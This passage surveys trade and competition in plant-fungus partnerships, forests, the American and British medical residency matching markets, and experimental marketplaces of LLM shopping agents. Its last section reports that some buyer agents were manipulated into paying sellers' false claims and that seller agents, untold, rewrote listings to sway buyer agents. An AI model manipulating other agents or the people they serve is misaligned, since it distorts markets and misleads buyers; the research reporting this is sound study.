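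To check whether the clover simply suited that species, Kiers and colleagues grew root cultures and fungi in dishes with separate compartments, where they could control what each could supply. When they gave phosphorus to one part of the generous fungus and none to another, the roots sent more carbon to the part that had it. In the reverse experiment, a fungus attached to two roots sent more phosphorus to the root with more sugar. One of the less generous fungi also took up phosphorus but stored much of it in long chains that the plant cannot use, and it did not receive more carbon when given extra phosphorus.

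Kiers and colleagues concluded that neither side can enslave the other, because both can shift their trade elsewhere. Discover's *The world's biggest market (and it's underground)* contrasts this with the bacteria that supply nitrogen to clover and beans. These bacteria cannot move once they have settled in a root, and the plant can cut off oxygen to those that supply too little nitrogen.

Fungi may respond to differences in price. In *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019) attached glowing particles of two colours to phosphorus and placed it in two patches that a single fungus could reach. The total was always the same, but the split was 50:50, 70:30 or 90:10. The fungus passed more phosphorus to its host root with the 90:10 split than with the 50:50 split. It also moved phosphorus from the rich patch to the poor one,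 where it gained more growth for each unit it traded, much as a merchant buys where goods are cheap and sells where they are dear. However, Whiteside and colleagues did not directly track the carbon the fungus received in return, but inferred it from the fungus's growth.

### Carbon without a price

The same observations have a simpler explanation. A plant that is short of phosphorus cannot turn all its sugar into growth. The surplus goes to whatever takes it up, and a fungus with plenty of phosphorus grows faster and so takes up more. Fungi with more phosphorus would then receive more carbon even if the plant did not compare fungi.

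Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024), in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?*, reviewed the evidence and found that it fits this account better than the market one. They found no evidence that the nutrients a fungus delivers directly control how much carbon the plant gives it, though they did not rule out a direct link. When fungi stunted a plant, the cause appeared to be poor nutrient supply rather than the loss of carbon. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, report that plants clearly control where fungi enter and how long each point of contact lasts, but that nobody has properly shown that plants treat individual contacts according to what each delivers. Showing this would require measuring, at the same contact, what the fungus supplied, how the plant responded and whether the contact survived.

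The size of the reward is also a problem for the market account. *Reciprocal exchange of limiting resources* describes a wild onion with a different fungus on each half of its roots. The better fungus delivered about 40 times as much phosphorus as the worse one but received only about three times as much carbon, so the worse fungus got some 13 times as much carbon per unit of phosphorus. In a competitive market, such different exchange rates for the same good would not persist.

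By contrast, the 2026 study *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* used robotic imaging to estimate the flows between plant and fungus. It found that the carbon a fungus received rose in proportion to the phosphorus it supplied, at the same rate for several strains on the same host. A single market price would produce this pattern, but so would fixed chemistry. Distinguishing between them would require testing whether the rate changes when supply or demand does.

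Competition between fungi seems to matter. Argüello, O'Brien and colleagues (2016), in *Options of partners improve carbon for phosphorus trade*, found that a less cooperative fungus delivered more phosphorus when the plant also had another fungus. But cooperation may survive without such competition. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, modelled one plant and one fungus with no choice of partners. Trade could still persist, because each organism's fitness affects the other's.

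Very unequal trade can also raise total output. Walder, Niemann and colleagues (2012), in *Mycorrhizal Networks*, grew flax and sorghum joined by a shared fungus. The flax contributed little carbon but took up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the fungus supplied, depending on the fungal species. The sorghum contributed a great deal of carbon for little return, yet its growth barely suffered, and the pair produced more than the average of the two crops grown separately. If the sorghum's carbon was surplus, the sorghum lost almost nothing by supplying it, while the flax benefited greatly. Such transfers can raise total output even when no partner rewards another.

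### Fungal networks in forests

Popular accounts go further and describe forests in which old trees feed young ones through fungal threads. Justine Karst and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers had overinterpreted the evidence and tended to cite favourable results. Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023), in *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, replied that the transfer is real. For example, labelled carbon from one sapling has turned up in the DNA of fungi on a neighbour's roots, and in the neighbour's stem. But they accept that the amounts are usually small and that no known mechanism lets a tree direct carbon to another tree, so the fungi probably drive the transfer.

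Shared fungi can even leave all the trees worse off. For *The mycorrhizal tragedy of the commons*, Henriksson, Franklin and colleagues (2021) planted 240 pine seedlings, six to a pot, and tightened wire round the stems of some to cut the flow of sugar to their roots. They then added labelled nitrogen and measured how much each seedling took up. They also ran a version of the experiment with wild pines in northern Sweden. From these results and a model, they concluded that a tree that feeds the shared fungus more carbon gains nitrogen at its neighbours' expense. But a better-fed fungus grows and keeps more nitrogen for itself.

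Their model makes the nitrogen that reaches the trees equal to what the fungus collects minus what it keeps. With illustrative numbers, let this be 12C/(C + 1) − 1.5C, where C is the total carbon from two trees, and let each tree's share match its share of the carbon:

| Carbon from tree 1 | Carbon from tree 2 | Nitrogen to tree 1 | Nitrogen to tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
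| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Each tree gains by doubling the carbon it gives the fungus, whatever the other does, but when both do so, both end up with less nitrogen than they started with. The fungus rewards its better suppliers, just as the market account requires, and those rewards lead the trees to waste carbon. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because the experiments inferred the flow of carbon from the strangling rather than measuring it.

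### Tall trees and crowded roots

A forest receives the same sunlight whether its leaves are one metre above the ground or thirty. A trunk mostly lifts a tree's leaves out of its neighbours' shade and lets them shade the neighbours instead. Suppose two plants share enough light to make 20 units of sugar, and growing a trunk uses 6 units. If both stay short, each gets 10. If only one grows a trunk, it makes 18 units and keeps 12 after growing the trunk, while the short plant gets 2. If both grow trunks, they split the light equally again and each keeps 4.

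A short plant among tall ones gets 2 instead of 4, so it leaves fewer offspring and tallness persists. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly the whole population follows it. If E(X, Y) is the payoff to an individual that plays X against one that plays Y, strategy S is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). Tallness is stable because 4 > 2, but shortness is not, because a tall mutant in a short population gets 12 instead of 10.

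This definition compares strategies only within a population. Plants in the short population get 10 units each and those in the tall one get 4, but selection acts on differences between neighbours, and within any population the taller plant does better. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a kind of Nash equilibrium, and it can be as bad for the group as the crowded road in Pigou's example. The loss falls only on the plants, and birds that nest in trees and people who build with timber benefit from the height.

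Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, measured a similar loss underground. They grew soybeans either alone or in pairs that shared twice the soil and nutrients, so each plant had the same amount available. A plant growing alone gains little from extra roots, because they take up nutrients that its other roots would have reached. In shared soil, some of the nutrients they take up would otherwise have gone to the neighbour.

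| | Plants with their own soil | Plants that shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of a seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed per plant (the product of these) | 3.3 g | 2.6 g |

The plants that shared soil grew 85% more root by weight than the plants with their own soil, but weighed no more in total. They had grown roots instead of seed, and the plants with their own soil produced 30% more seed.

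Critics object that each plant sharing a pot could spread through twice as much soil, and plants may grow more roots in a bigger pot whether or not they have a neighbour. The neighbour also depletes the nutrients, so the two groups did not face the same conditions. Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, defends the design on the grounds that depletion by a neighbour is the cause under study, so adding nutrients to compensate would remove the effect. In Cabal's reconstruction of the original model, the net gain per plant is 31% lower for pairs than for plants on their own, and 40% lower when ten plants share. Cabal also cites an experiment in which soybeans did not grow extra roots when a fine mesh kept their roots apart but let chemical signals through. The plants seem to respond to scarcer nutrients and not to the neighbour itself.

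The defence's logic is reasonable, but the size of the loss is less certain. In another soybean trial, plants with root neighbours again put more into their roots, but they grew larger overall and did not devote a smaller share to seed.

### Whether a large ecosystem settles

Even a wasteful ecosystem might at least be steady. Ecologists once widely believed that having more species, with more links between them, made it steadier. Robert May challenged this in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972) with a model of S species near an equilibrium. Each species affects any other with probability C. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Left alone, each species would return to its equilibrium level at a rate of 1. May found that a large system of this kind almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

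σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1.

With 100 species, a one-in-ten chance of a link and σ = 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the system is stable. Adding 25 species with the same chance of a link raises it to 1.06, which makes the system unstable. Roughly speaking, about 12 others now affect each species instead of 10. Their random effects partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of their number and eventually exceeds the species' own tendency to return to equilibrium.

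Real species do not affect each other at random. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2012) that the kind of link between species strongly affects stability. If every link joins a predator to its prey, and the strengths follow a bell curve, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the links are an even mix of competition and mutual benefit, it falls to about 0.61. The example with 125 species would therefore be stable as a food web, while even the one with 100 would be unstable if its links were an even mix of competition and mutual benefit. Predation creates negative feedback, since more hares feed more foxes, which then eat more hares. When two species help each other, growth in one increases the other, which is positive feedback.

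May's condition covers only small disturbances and assumes an equilibrium at which every species survives, but populations can rise and fall for centuries without any species dying out. Real ecosystems are also what remains after many species have disappeared, so they may be very different from random ones. The result means we can't assume that complexity generally makes ecosystems stable, but it doesn't show that ecosystems with many species are fragile. The most stable webs in the later model are those in which species eat each other, so stability is a poor guide to how well the members fare.

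### Why markets might do better than nature

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, sharply distinguished ecosystems from markets. In both, evolving things interact under rules, but the rules differ, and so do the strategies that survive.

| | Biological ecosystem | Idealised market |
|---|---|---|
| Taking goods by force | Possible and common | Impossible |
| Property | Whatever an organism can defend | Secure until the owner hands it over |
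| Identity | Open to mimicry | Protected by trademarks that nobody can forge |
| Stable strategy | "Teeth and armor" | "Productive and wary" |

A cheetah doesn't need a gazelle's consent to eat it, so both species put a lot of resources into speed. A trader who cannot seize goods has to offer something in return, so buyer and seller both want the deal to happen. Sellers still harm their rivals, by serving customers better.

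Fraud remains possible, and Miller and Drexler rely on repeated dealing to control it. They use Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. In each round, both got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated, while a lone cheat got 5 and its victim nothing. The winner, called Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Over 200 rounds, two Tit for Tat players earn 600 points each, and two constant cheats earn 200 each. When a constant cheat plays Tit for Tat, the cheat earns 204 and Tit for Tat earns 199. Tit for Tat does better on average than constant cheating if more than about one opponent in 400 plays Tit for Tat and the rest always cheat. Trademarks and published reviews extend this deterrent to dealings between strangers, because a seller who cheats one buyer can lose the next.

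Part of their evidence is that ecology textbooks print food webs while economics textbooks print webs of trade, but this is weak evidence of how common either relationship is. The comparison is also uneven because it sets actual nature against an idealised market without theft, forgery or government. They acknowledged the idealisation and offered many of their points as hypotheses to test. They wanted to design markets inside computer systems, where a program can make theft impossible. A later section covers those proposals.

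### Where the rules are weak

Under Axelrod's payoffs, a cheat that could return under a new name each round would exploit a Tit for Tat player every time, because Tit for Tat cooperates with any new partner. Over 200 rounds the cheat would earn 1,000 points and the honest player nothing, whereas two honest players would earn 600 each. Repeated dealing therefore does not protect an agent that cannot recognise a past cheat, or one that loses more by checking the goods than by being cheated occasionally.

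Physical facts, as well as laws, can protect trade. An aphid supplies sugar only while it lives, and a roaming client fish can swim away from a bad cleaner. Such facts partly replace property and reputation, which is why trade can arise in nature at all. This protection is easily disrupted, as Way showed by giving the ants more sugar. Even in the old partnership between plants and fungi, MykoWeb describes plants that take both minerals and sugar from fungi and give nothing back.

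The soybean case supports Miller and Drexler's view of property, since dividing the soil was enough to stop the waste. Other forms of waste and power can arise without theft or fraud. The pricing programs, for example, kept prices high without taking anything by force. Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues (2016), in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, showed in a model that an organism can gain by limiting its partner's access to a resource, because the partner then has to accept worse terms. This sometimes sustains cooperation that would otherwise collapse, and the restricted partner may end up better or worse off. In a human market, it would resemble a supplier buying up its customers' alternatives.

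Trees are the harder case for the argument. Even if each tree owned its patch of ground and had perfect protection from theft, it could still gain by growing tall enough to shade the next patch. A limit on height or a charge for casting shade would help them, but secure property, sound money and trademarks provide neither.

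## The American market for newly qualified doctors

American hospitals raced to hire new doctors earlier than their rivals, much as trees compete to grow taller. Unlike trees, the hospitals and medical schools could meet and change the rules, but they didn't find rules that worked until the early 1950s. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) traces this history largely through the medical associations' own reports.

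### Hiring two years ahead

Internships, the first hospital jobs for medical graduates, appeared around 1900. There were always more internships than graduates, so hospitals competed for good students, partly by signing them slightly before rival hospitals did. As a result, the usual hiring date moved earlier, a process economists call unravelling. Hospitals had usually hired at the end of the fourth and final year of medical school. By 1939 most were hiring around Christmas of the final year, and by 1944 at the start of the third year, two years before the job began.

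Early hiring suited neither hospitals nor students, because hospitals chose interns without knowing their final grades and students spent much of their last year looking for jobs. But each hospital gained by hiring a little earlier than the others, just as each firm in the opening section gained by cutting its price.

Appeals to restraint failed. In the 1920s, Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April of the final year and hoped others would follow, but soon gave up. New York's medical schools later agreed to hold back letters of recommendation. Hospitals in two neighbouring cities then filled all their internships before the end of the third year, and the schools quickly dropped the rule.

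In 1945 American medical schools agreed not to release transcripts or references before the end of the third year. This worked because early hiring disrupted the schools' teaching and gave them no advantage, so they had little reason to break the agreement. Over the next few years they moved the release date into the final year, and hospitals hired later too.

Early offers need people willing to accept them, so not every market unravels. In *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply*, Niederle, Roth and Ünver (2010) present a model and an experiment in which hiring can become inefficiently early only when demand and supply are comparable. The doctors' market looks too lopsided to meet that condition, with about 9,300 internships for 6,000 graduates in 1950. It probably unravelled because students were competing for the good internships, which were much scarcer.

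### Offers that expired within hours

Fixing the date created a new problem. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital, and a place on the waiting list at a second choice, would delay answering for as long as possible. Meanwhile, the hospital could not offer the place to anyone else. If students took ten days to answer, a hospital that received three refusals in a row would make its fourth offer a month after its first, and by then its other candidates might have gone elsewhere. Hospitals therefore pressed for shorter deadlines:

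| Agreement | Time students had to answer |
|---|---|
| For 1945 | 10 days |
| For 1946 | A week, from 1 to 8 July |
| 1949 | None guaranteed, after hospitals rejected 12 hours as too long |
| 1950 | 12 hours, with no telephone calls in the meantime |

Shorter deadlines left less time for offers and refusals without reducing the number the market needed. In *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match*, Roth quotes F. J. Mullin, a dean at the University of Chicago's medical school, who complained that telegraph offices could not deliver all the offers at once and that hospitals telephoned students to demand an answer. Some students panicked and accepted internships far down their lists. Others accepted one offer and broke their word when a better one arrived.

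### How the clearing house works

Mullin proposed a central clearing house. Students would still apply to hospitals and have interviews, but each student and hospital would then submit a ranked list, and the clearing house would use the lists to assign students to hospitals. This is closer to central assignment than the double auction is, although the assignment depends entirely on the lists and taking part was voluntary.

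The medical associations tested a procedure in 1950–51 that first matched students and hospitals who had ranked each other first. It then matched students with their first-choice hospital if the hospital had ranked them second, and so on. A small example, adapted from Roth, shows what was wrong with it. Each hospital has one place:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
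| Ana | City | Lake | Mercy |
| Ben | Lake | Mercy | City |
| Cara | City | Mercy | Lake |
| City Hospital | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| Lake Hospital | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Mercy Hospital | Cara | Ben | Ana |

No student and hospital rank each other first, so the procedure next sends Ben to Lake and Cara to City, which leaves Ana with Mercy, her last choice. Lake wanted Ana most, so she would have got the job there by pretending it was her first choice. Students noticed this flaw, and W. Hardy Hendren, then at Harvard Medical School, organised a national committee that proposed a different procedure. The associations adopted it.

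The trial result is also unstable. A matching is stable if nobody has a partner they find unacceptable and no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. Ana and Lake do prefer each other, so they have a reason to ignore the result and make their own arrangement.

The students' procedure always produces a stable matching. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, who did not know of the doctors' market, published a simpler equivalent in 1962, now called deferred acceptance. In one version, doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference. Each hospital keeps the best applicant so far, without committing itself, and rejects the rest:

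| Round | Applications | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Cara to City, Ben to Lake | City rejects Ana |
| 2 | Ana to Lake | Lake rejects Ben |
| 3 | Ben to Mercy | None |

Ana goes to Lake, Ben to Mercy and Cara to City. The result is stable because any hospital a doctor would have preferred has already rejected that doctor for someone it likes better, and a hospital only replaces its applicant with one it prefers.

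If hospitals make the offers instead, each has a different first choice, so nobody rejects an offer, and Ben goes to City, Ana to Lake and Cara to Mercy. This match is also stable, but Ben now has his last choice. In general, the side that makes the offers gets the best stable result for all its members, and the other side gets its worst. The other side can also gain by misreporting. If Ben leaves City off his list, City turns to Cara, who gives up Mercy for it, and Mercy then offers its place to Ben. Roth proved that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting the best strategy for everyone.

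In its first year, the clearing house, now called the National Resident Matching Program, or the Match, placed 98% of the 5,681 participating students in internships, and 84% got their first choice. It used a procedure equivalent to the hospitals' version until 1998, when it switched to the doctors' version. The switch followed what Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, call two years of heated controversy. It probably changed few people's jobs. Their later paper, *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, reports that the set of stable matchings is surprisingly small, because each applicant interviews for only a small fraction of the positions.

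In the 1970s, a growing number of married couples found jobs outside the clearing house. The clearing house now lets couples rank pairs of jobs, but a stable matching may still not exist when two doctors need jobs near each other.

### Seven British schemes

The success of the Match does not show that stability was the reason, since any clearing house might have ended the rush. Britain offered a better test. Hiring there had also unravelled by the 1960s, and various regions set up clearing houses with different procedures. Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, obtained exact descriptions of seven:

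| Scheme | Stable results | Outcome by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Yes | Still in use |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Yes, with rare exceptions | Still in use |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Not always | Abandoned |
| Birmingham, 1966 | Not always | Abandoned |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Not always | Abandoned |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Not always | Still in use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Not always | Still in use |

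Newcastle multiplied the two sides' rankings of each other and made the matches with the lowest products first. If a consultant (the senior doctor who supervises the job) and a student rank each other third, their product is 9. If another student ranks the consultant first and the consultant ranks that student sixth, their product is 6, so that student gets the job. The consultant ends up with a sixth choice, and the student who missed out may do equally badly.

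The safest course was for a student and a consultant to agree privately to rank each other first, because the product of their rankings was then 1 and they were certain to match. Each private agreement left fewer good jobs and students for everyone else, so more people made them. Near the end of the scheme, students and consultants in Newcastle listed only a first choice in up to 80% of cases. The scheme failed even though students could get a job only by matching through the clearing house.

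The London Hospital scheme instead gave points for each ranking (20 for a first choice, 14 for a second, 9 for a third) and maximised the total. In one of Roth's examples with three students, the only stable matching scores 98, but another scores 108 by separating a student and a consultant who rank each other first. A matching can therefore be stable, meaning that no pair has a reason to leave it, without giving the greatest total satisfaction.

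Seven schemes are a small sample, and two unstable ones survived. Both were in the smallest markets, each serving a single medical school, where organisers considered it "pretty bad form" to refuse an assigned job. A stable scheme in one region also could not stop other regions from hiring early. In 1987, a government working group found that some jobs were being advertised 18 months ahead.

### The same comparison in a laboratory

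The British regions also differed in size and local custom. Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, removed those differences by testing the Newcastle procedure and deferred acceptance in otherwise identical laboratory markets. Each market had six firms and six workers, and half of each group were "high productivity". A match with a high-productivity partner was worth about $15, and any other match about $5. Each market lasted three periods, and a firm could make one offer per period. Matching in the first period cost each partner $2, and matching in the second cost $1.

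Kagel and Roth ran three sessions with each of two clearing-house procedures, which they described to participants in the same words. In each session, participants first went through ten markets without a clearing house, and early matching increased. In the next 15 markets, a clearing house matched everyone still available in the last period.

| Average cost of early matches per market | Deferred acceptance | Newcastle procedure |
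|---|---|---|
| Last five markets without a clearing house | $8.14 | $7.34 |
| Last five markets with one | $1.74 | $6.14 |

Early matching continued at first under both procedures. Some participants tried to match early, failed, and so found out how the clearing house would treat them. With deferred acceptance, highly productive workers learned that they could safely wait, and they began refusing early offers before firms stopped making them. The Newcastle procedure often paired highly productive participants with less productive partners, so the highly productive ones had a reason to keep matching early.

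The choice of procedure mattered much less in sessions where a bad match cost highly productive participants $5 instead of $10. Stable clearing houses do not always survive. Vancouver law firms left one in 1995, and American periodontists, who specialise in gum disease, left another in 1997.

### Stability without a clearing house

A market can also reach a stable matching with no one in charge. Suppose it starts from any matching, and a doctor and a hospital pair up because they prefer each other to their current situation, leaving any previous partners free. Then another such pair, chosen at random, does the same, and so on. Roth and Vande Vate (1990), in *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching*, proved that this process reaches a stable matching with probability one. Doctors and hospitals need only recognise a better partner who would accept them.

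In the example above, the unstable trial result puts Ana at Mercy, Ben at Lake and Cara at City. Suppose Ana and Lake match with each other, which leaves Ben and Mercy free. If Ben and Mercy then match, the result is stable. But City also prefers Ben to Cara, and Ben prefers City to having no job. If Ben goes to City instead, Cara loses her place. If she then goes to Mercy, the market settles at the stable matching that is best for the hospitals.

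The proof shows that a fairly short sequence of such moves leads from any matching to a stable one. A market that moves at random will eventually follow one of these sequences, but this may take a very long time. If a sequence has ten moves and each has a one-in-five chance of coming next, the chance of completing it in one attempt is about one in ten million. The market may reach a stable matching by another route, but the proof does not show that it will do so quickly.

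In *Uncoordinated Two-Sided Matching Markets*, Ackermann, Goldberg and colleagues (2010) constructed markets in which the number of moves needed to reach a stable matching almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of participants. A matching in these markets is stable only if everyone on one side has a partner at the same position on their list, such as their third choice. Once about 94% of them do, at least seven of every nine moves that change this share reduce it, so the market tends to move away from stability when it gets close.

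These are worst cases. Ackermann and colleagues also found that the market settles after a moderate number of moves if nobody has a partner at the start and members of one side take turns approaching the best partner who would accept them. This process is close to deferred acceptance without a clearing house. Rudov (2024), in *Fragile Stable Matchings*, reports that laboratory markets mostly reach stability when people can easily find and approach each other. Real participants also plan ahead, and Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv (2025) showed that strategic agents with aligned preferences settle much faster than agents who follow the simple rules in the earlier models.

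But in Rudov's simulations, random markets typically moved far from stability and took a very long time to return, even when only one pair had a reason to leave at the start. In the meantime, many participants had the wrong partner or none.

The guarantee is weak when offers expire, because it depends on unlimited time and on everyone being free to leave a partner for a better one. In 1949 an intern might have had minutes to decide and was then supposed to honour an acceptance. The market stops at whatever matching it has reached when time runs out if acceptances are binding, and hospitals cannot rely on them if they are not. Either way, a hospital that fears an unfilled place has a reason to hire before the official date, which starts the unravelling again.

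The market for American clinical psychologists showed that even good rules may not help if time is short. Before the market adopted a clearing house in 1999, employers hired by telephone on a single day, under rules very similar to deferred acceptance. Candidates answered quickly, but the day still ended before the market had cleared, much as rounds of the double auction ended while some LLM agents were still closing the spread. Employers therefore pressed candidates to commit beforehand. A clearing house can run the same offers and rejections on a computer, so an applicant can hold an offer without keeping anyone waiting.

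### The dispute over pay

The main objection to the Match is that it holds down pay. In May 2002 a group of residents, as interns are now called, sued the Association of American Medical Colleges and others. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match*, they alleged an anticompetitive conspiracy that kept their wages low and their hours long.

The argument has some force, because hospitals set salaries before the Match and do not negotiate them with individual applicants. Suppose a hospital with 20 residents is willing to pay $5,000 extra to attract one particular doctor. Without personal offers, it would have to raise the salary for all 20 places, which would cost $100,000, so it is unlikely to do it. Applicants also cannot use one hospital's offer to get a better one from another, since the Match gives them only one result.

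Before the case came to trial, Congress passed the Pension Funding Equity Act of 2004, which declared that running or joining a residency match does not break antitrust law and barred plaintiffs from using a match as evidence in antitrust cases. The Act did not protect agreements between hospitals to fix pay. The court dismissed the case later that year. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the exemption in May 2025.

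Defenders of the Match reply that the clearing house does not cause low pay. Roth notes that hospitals customarily fixed salaries in advance in the early 1950s too, and residents may accept low pay because they value the training. The most direct evidence comes from gastroenterologists, who used a clearing house from 1986 until they abandoned it in the late 1990s. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement*, found that hospitals hired earlier and more locally afterwards, but that the clearing house did not seem to have affected wages.

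This is good evidence that abolishing the Match alone would not raise pay. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if hospitals had to bid for individual doctors, which they might not do even without a clearing house. Roth helped design the current procedure and has been a paid consultant to the Match, so he is not a neutral party.

More recent lawsuits concern the stage before the Match rather than residents' pay. Electronic forms make it easy to apply to many hospitals, and Roth (2026) argues in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* that congestion has moved from offers to applications and interviews. In July 2026 Thalamus, which makes software for this stage, sued a competitor over alleged anticompetitive conduct. Separately, a doctor filed a proposed class action against the Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the main application system.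 Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says* reports that the doctor accuses the association of monopolising application platforms and charging fees above competitive levels.

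## Experimental marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell

Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated marketplace where LLM agents shop, and teams at Anthropic and Princeton University have since built others. The agents in these markets search, haggle and pay in ordinary language. They have much more freedom than the agents in the double auctions and pricing games, and can fail in more ways. In Microsoft's marketplace, agents have taken the first offer they received, much as some medical students did in the late 1940s when hospitals gave them only hours to answer, although the agents had no deadline.

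### Choosing a restaurant

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave an agent to every customer and every business. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer's agent could search for businesses, question them and pay for an offer it chose. A business's agent could answer questions and make offers. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

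Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

A customer's utility is fit times value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, a customer who wants one at a restaurant with live music values that meal at $22. Buying it for $12 gives a utility of $10. Buying the flautas for $9 at a restaurant without music gives −$9, because fit is 0. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities, and it excludes the businesses' profits.

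Welfare would be highest if every customer knew all the menus, prices and extras and bought from the cheapest business that met their needs. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this maximum when the search tool returned the three best matches. Agents did less well when they had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten businesses. Even then, the commercial models beat a simulated shopper who knew every menu and price but not the extras, and who always bought from the cheapest business. The agents had learned about the extras by asking questions.

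Longer search results hurt these agents, although in theory they cannot hurt a shopper, who is free to ignore the extra options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list, but this did not lead to better purchases.

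### The first offer usually wins

One likely reason for the decline is that agents rarely wait for more offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and seldom accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, but this does not hold in every case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of about 4.5.

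When agents tend to take the first offer they receive, businesses have a reason to compete on speed instead of price. Suppose two restaurants can each make a meal for $8. One charges $10 and replies immediately, while the other charges $9 and replies a minute later. If agents take the first offer 90% of the time, the faster restaurant makes an average of $1.80 per customer and the slower one makes 10 cents. The slower restaurant would gain very little by lowering its price and a great deal by replying faster, so competition no longer pushes prices down.

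How much customers lose is less clear. Taking the first offer saves time and harms the customer only when a better offer is on its way, which is more likely when the agent has written to many businesses that do not suit the customer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this explains the trouble with long lists, but they did not distinguish this from the possibility that long lists confuse the models.

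A marketplace could hold offers and deliver them together, as a clearing house does, but agents might then favour whichever offer is at the top. The stronger models of 2025 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards the first options listed. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests what booking agents prefer, interprets a model's choices only after tests show that order does not affect them.

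Sellers can also influence buyer agents through what they write. Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation, whereas GPT-4o and some small open models often paid businesses that made false claims. Some manipulation may happen even when the selling agent's owner is honest. *Toolflation* (2026) used newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to study 20 markets in which ten copies of a model competed to sell to a buyer agent. The sellers distorted these markets by rewriting their descriptions to appeal to the buyer agent, although nobody had told them to.

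Magentic Marketplace cannot show whether a market reaches an equilibrium, because its agents do not learn from one purchase to the next. For example, a slow restaurant never finds out why it is losing orders, and customers do not remember bad meals. Its models are also more than a year old.

### Real goods and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents running the company's Claude models trade their real belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees. In the one market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

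Three more markets ran at the same time with the same people and goods, purely for comparison. Every agent in the real market and in one of the others ran Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different agents got for the same item. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was.

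Most of the price gap is a transfer between buyer and seller, since the bike changes hands either way. People with Haiku agents also completed about two fewer deals each, which may mean that some worthwhile trades never happened, or only that Opus agents got to them first. Anthropic cautions that the price gap could be overstated if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, without knowing which was which. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The group is too small to establish that people cannot tell the difference, but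 these participants compared four sets of results side by side, and an ordinary customer would see only one.

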